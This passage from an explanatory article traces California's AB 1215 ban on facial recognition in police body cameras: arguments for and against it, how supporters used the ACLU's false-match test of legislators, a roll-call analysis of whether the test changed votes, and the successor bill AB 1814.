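Ting's main objection was to surveillance. In *Ting Proposal Banning Facial Recognition Technology In Police Body Cameras Heads to the Governor* (2019), a press release from his office, he said the technology would turn body cameras into a "24-hour surveillance tool". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agreed. EFF reported that its activist Nathan Sheard told the Assembly in May that Californians would have to choose between avoiding the police and having their images stored "as perpetual candidates for suspicion". The Legislature made a similar argument in the law's findings, warning that crime victims, undocumented people and people with unpaid fines might stop going to the police for help.

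Associations of sheriffs and police chiefs opposed the bill, as did the Los Angeles Police Protective League, the city's police union. At a Senate hearing in June, Cory Salzillo of the sheriffs' association said face recognition could help police identify suspects and redact footage, Courthouse News reported. Darryl Lucien, representing the union, said the software would become more accurate as cameras improved, and asked Ting to consider amendments instead of a blanket ban. Another union official, Lou Turriaga, said the technology could help find felons and abducted children.

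No California police agency was using face recognition with its body cameras at the time, according to a *USA Today* report cited by the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), a group that campaigns against federal power and welcomed the bill. To opponents, this meant the ban addressed an abuse that had not happened. But the ban was also easier to pass because no agency had to give anything up. At least one agency had apparently been interested, since the ACLU of Southern California said Microsoft had refused to let a California police agency use its software with body cameras.

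The day before the Senate vote, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, proposed regulation instead of a ban. *Banning Facial Recognition in Police Body Cameras Will Make Californians Less Safe* (2019) suggested that police delete irrelevant face data after a set period and search only for particular groups, such as missing children or people with outstanding warrants. ITIF also wanted the law to require a high threshold for matches. It argued that face recognition could reduce unlawful stops, because officers would have less excuse to stop someone whose face matched nobody on a warrant list.

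The ACLU used Amazon's default threshold, though ITIF accused it of setting "artificially low" thresholds. Requiring a higher threshold would probably have prevented most false matches like those in the test, but it would not have addressed Ting's objection to surveillance. The final law contained no rule on thresholds because it banned the searches outright.

### How supporters used the test

Supporters of the bill were already arguing before the California test that the software made too many mistakes. When the Assembly passed the bill in May, Ting warned of "perpetual police line-ups", according to Biometric Update's *California Assembly moves to ban facial recognition in police body cameras*. In June he told the Senate committee that the technology was not ready for "prime time" and cited the false matches of 28 members of Congress. He used both phrases again after the California test,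 when he could name himself and his colleagues as examples.

The ACLU's campaign sheet listed the names of matched legislators under the words "YES on AB 1215". Ting asked voters in *Are You Next?*, a message on his official website, "If my colleagues and I were mistakenly flagged as suspects, could you be next?" The ACLU cited the test again in its press release when the Senate passed the bill, and Ting did so in his release the next day.

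None of these four texts mentioned the 80% threshold or Amazon's objection to it, or named Amazon or Rekognition as the source of the 26 false matches. They attributed the matches to "face recognition technology" or "the software", which made a result from one product at one setting sound like a result about the technology in general. Ting's release also said the share of lawmakers of color among the 26 illustrated the technology's biases, although chance could easily explain that share.

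AB 1215 included a finding that the technology had been "repeatedly demonstrated to misidentify women, young people, and people of color". The finding did not mention legislators or the ACLU, and the test could not have supported all of it because the ACLU had published no results by age or sex.

The finding probably predates the test. According to the California Legislature, the February version of the bill only tightened guidelines on how long police should keep body camera footage, and contained no findings or ban. Plural Policy's *AB 1215* (2019) lists four later amendments, on 8 and 25 April, 27 August and 6 September. The bill had become a ban on face recognition by the Assembly vote in May, so its supporters probably added the findings in April. EFF was making the argument by June, when it announced that Sheard would testify and said that error rates were higher for women, older people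 and people of color.

### Whether the test changed the outcome

Before the test, the bill had already passed an Assembly committee 7–1 in April, the full Assembly 45–17 on 9 May and a Senate committee 5–2 on 11 June, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA AB1215* (2019).

The Senate weakened AB 1215 after the test. The Assembly had passed a permanent ban, but the Senate amended the bill on 27 August so that the ban would expire in 2027, and on 6 September it moved the expiry date up to 2023. The ACLU of Southern California credited the three-year limit to Ting, who later said that the bill "only passed with a three year moratorium". If he was right, the test had not won enough support in the Senate for a permanent ban.

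The Senate passed the bill 22–15 on 11 September, one vote more than the 21 it needed. The bill would have failed without the test if at least two of the 22 voted yes because of it. That is possible, since 11 of the 40 senators were on the ACLU's list of false matches. One of them, Steven Bradford, presented the bill on the Senate floor.

According to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019), 20 Democrats and two Republicans in the Senate voted for the bill, while six Democrats and nine Republicans voted against it. All 11 Republican senators voted, including three whom the ACLU listed as falsely matched: Dahle, Jones and Morrell. Since only two Republicans voted yes, at least one of those three voted against the bill.

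The bill then went back to the Assembly, which accepted the Senate's changes by 47–21 on 12 September. The Assembly had passed a much stricter version by 45–17 in May, so the totals show no surge of support after the test.

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2019) records the September vote by name. Of the 14 Assembly members on the ACLU's list, 10 voted yes: Chau, Chiu, Diep, Garcia, Gray, Jones-Sawyer, Kamlager-Dove, Santiago, Stone and Ting. Bigelow and Ramos voted no, and Cooper and Rodriguez did not vote. The Assembly had two members named Garcia, but both voted yes, so the count is the same whichever one the software matched.

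Of the 14 matched Assembly members, 10 (71%) voted yes, compared with 57% of the others. This is weak evidence that the test won votes, because a random group of 14 from the 79 members would include at least 10 yes voters about 24% of the time. The matched group also had a slightly larger share of Democrats than the rest of the Assembly. Combining the journal with party totals from LegiScan gives a fairer comparison.

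| Assembly members | Yes | No | Not voting | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched Democrats | 9 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Other Democrats | 37 | 7 | 5 | 76% |
| Matched Republicans | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| All other members | 0 | 12 | 4 | 0% |

Among Democrats, the matched members were no more likely than their colleagues to support the bill. The unnamed 26th legislator may also have sat in the Assembly, but that would change the count by only one.

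Diep, one of two Assembly Republicans on the ACLU's list, cast the chamber's only Republican vote for the bill. His vote is the strongest hint in the roll call that the test influenced legislators, but he may have supported the bill before the test. Courthouse News reported that no Republican voted for it in May, while the Tenth Amendment Center reported that one did. Diep's vote did not affect the outcome, because he and four other supporters had their votes added after the roll call, when the bill already had 42 votes, one more than it needed.

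Comparing each member's votes in May and September would show who changed sides, but not why. Either the test or the new expiry date might have persuaded a member who switched to yes. Comparing matched and unmatched members could also miss the test's effect, because the results could alarm legislators who were not matched. If the test persuaded both groups equally, their votes would look the same.

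Ties to the police may also explain some of the votes. Symon (2019) reported in *RECAP*, an article for the news site California Globe, that most members voted with their parties but a few broke ranks because they were close to law enforcement organizations. Eight Assembly Democrats voted no in September, including Ramos, whom the software had falsely matched to an arrest photo.

The test may have helped Ting keep votes during a hard final month. But the records contain no clear sign that it won any new ones, and Ting himself credited the expiry date.

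### The law's expiry and the bills that followed

AB 1215 took effect on 1 January 2020. The ACLU of Southern California's *The Body Camera Accountability Act (AB 1215)* (2019) called California the largest state to block face recognition on body cameras. Oregon and New Hampshire already had similar bans.

EFF hoped the state would use the three years to study the technology's effects and then ban it permanently. But no California agency was using it, and police gained no experience with it during the ban, so there was little local evidence of its benefits or errors. Axon had also ruled out face recognition on its own cameras before the law passed, which makes it hard to say whether the law prevented any use.

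The ban expired on 1 January 2023. Three bills that came after AB 1215 failed: SB 1038, AB 642 and AB 1034. AB 1034, by Assemblymember Lori Wilson, had the same subject line as AB 1215. It went before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in April 2023, and the committee's analysis is titled *Law enforcement* (2023). In 2024, Ting said state law had "absolutely no parameters" for police use of face recognition. Cities could still pass their own bans.

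Ting's next bill, AB 1814, regulated police face searches instead of banning them, and it applied whatever camera had taken the photo. As the bill stood in July 2024, it barred police from arresting or searching someone, and judges from issuing a warrant, based solely on a face recognition match. It also required officers to consider that a match might be wrong. A person falsely arrested in violation of these rules could receive up to $25,000 plus legal fees, whereas AB 1215 had offered no damages.

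The California Police Chiefs Association had opposed AB 1215 but supported AB 1814. The association said face recognition had helped rescue 15,000 children in human trafficking cases in North America, and that police would need it for the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. The California Immigrant Policy Center had supported AB 1215 but joined a coalition that opposed AB 1814 and called it a "woefully inadequate band-aid". Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, wrote in the *Sacramento Bee* that the bill would make wrongful arrests more likely.

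The California Senate Judiciary Committee also had doubts, writing in its analysis that the Constitution probably already prevented police from relying on a match alone. In June 2019, police lobbyists had likewise argued against AB 1215 by telling senators that a match could not establish probable cause.

Police can also comply with a ban on relying solely on a match and still identify the wrong person. According to the committee, police in most misidentification cases had put the person the software found into a photo lineup. That person is likely to be a lookalike, so a witness may well make the same mistake. The match is then no longer the only evidence, but the witness's identification is not independent of it, because police included that person in the lineup because of the match. The committee also noted that AB 1814 did not require police to log or report their searches, which would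 make patterns of misuse hard to find.

By then the bill had passed the Senate Public Safety Committee 5–0. In its analysis, the Judiciary Committee cited the ACLU's test as evidence that face recognition often misidentifies people, but left out the 80% threshold and Amazon's objection.
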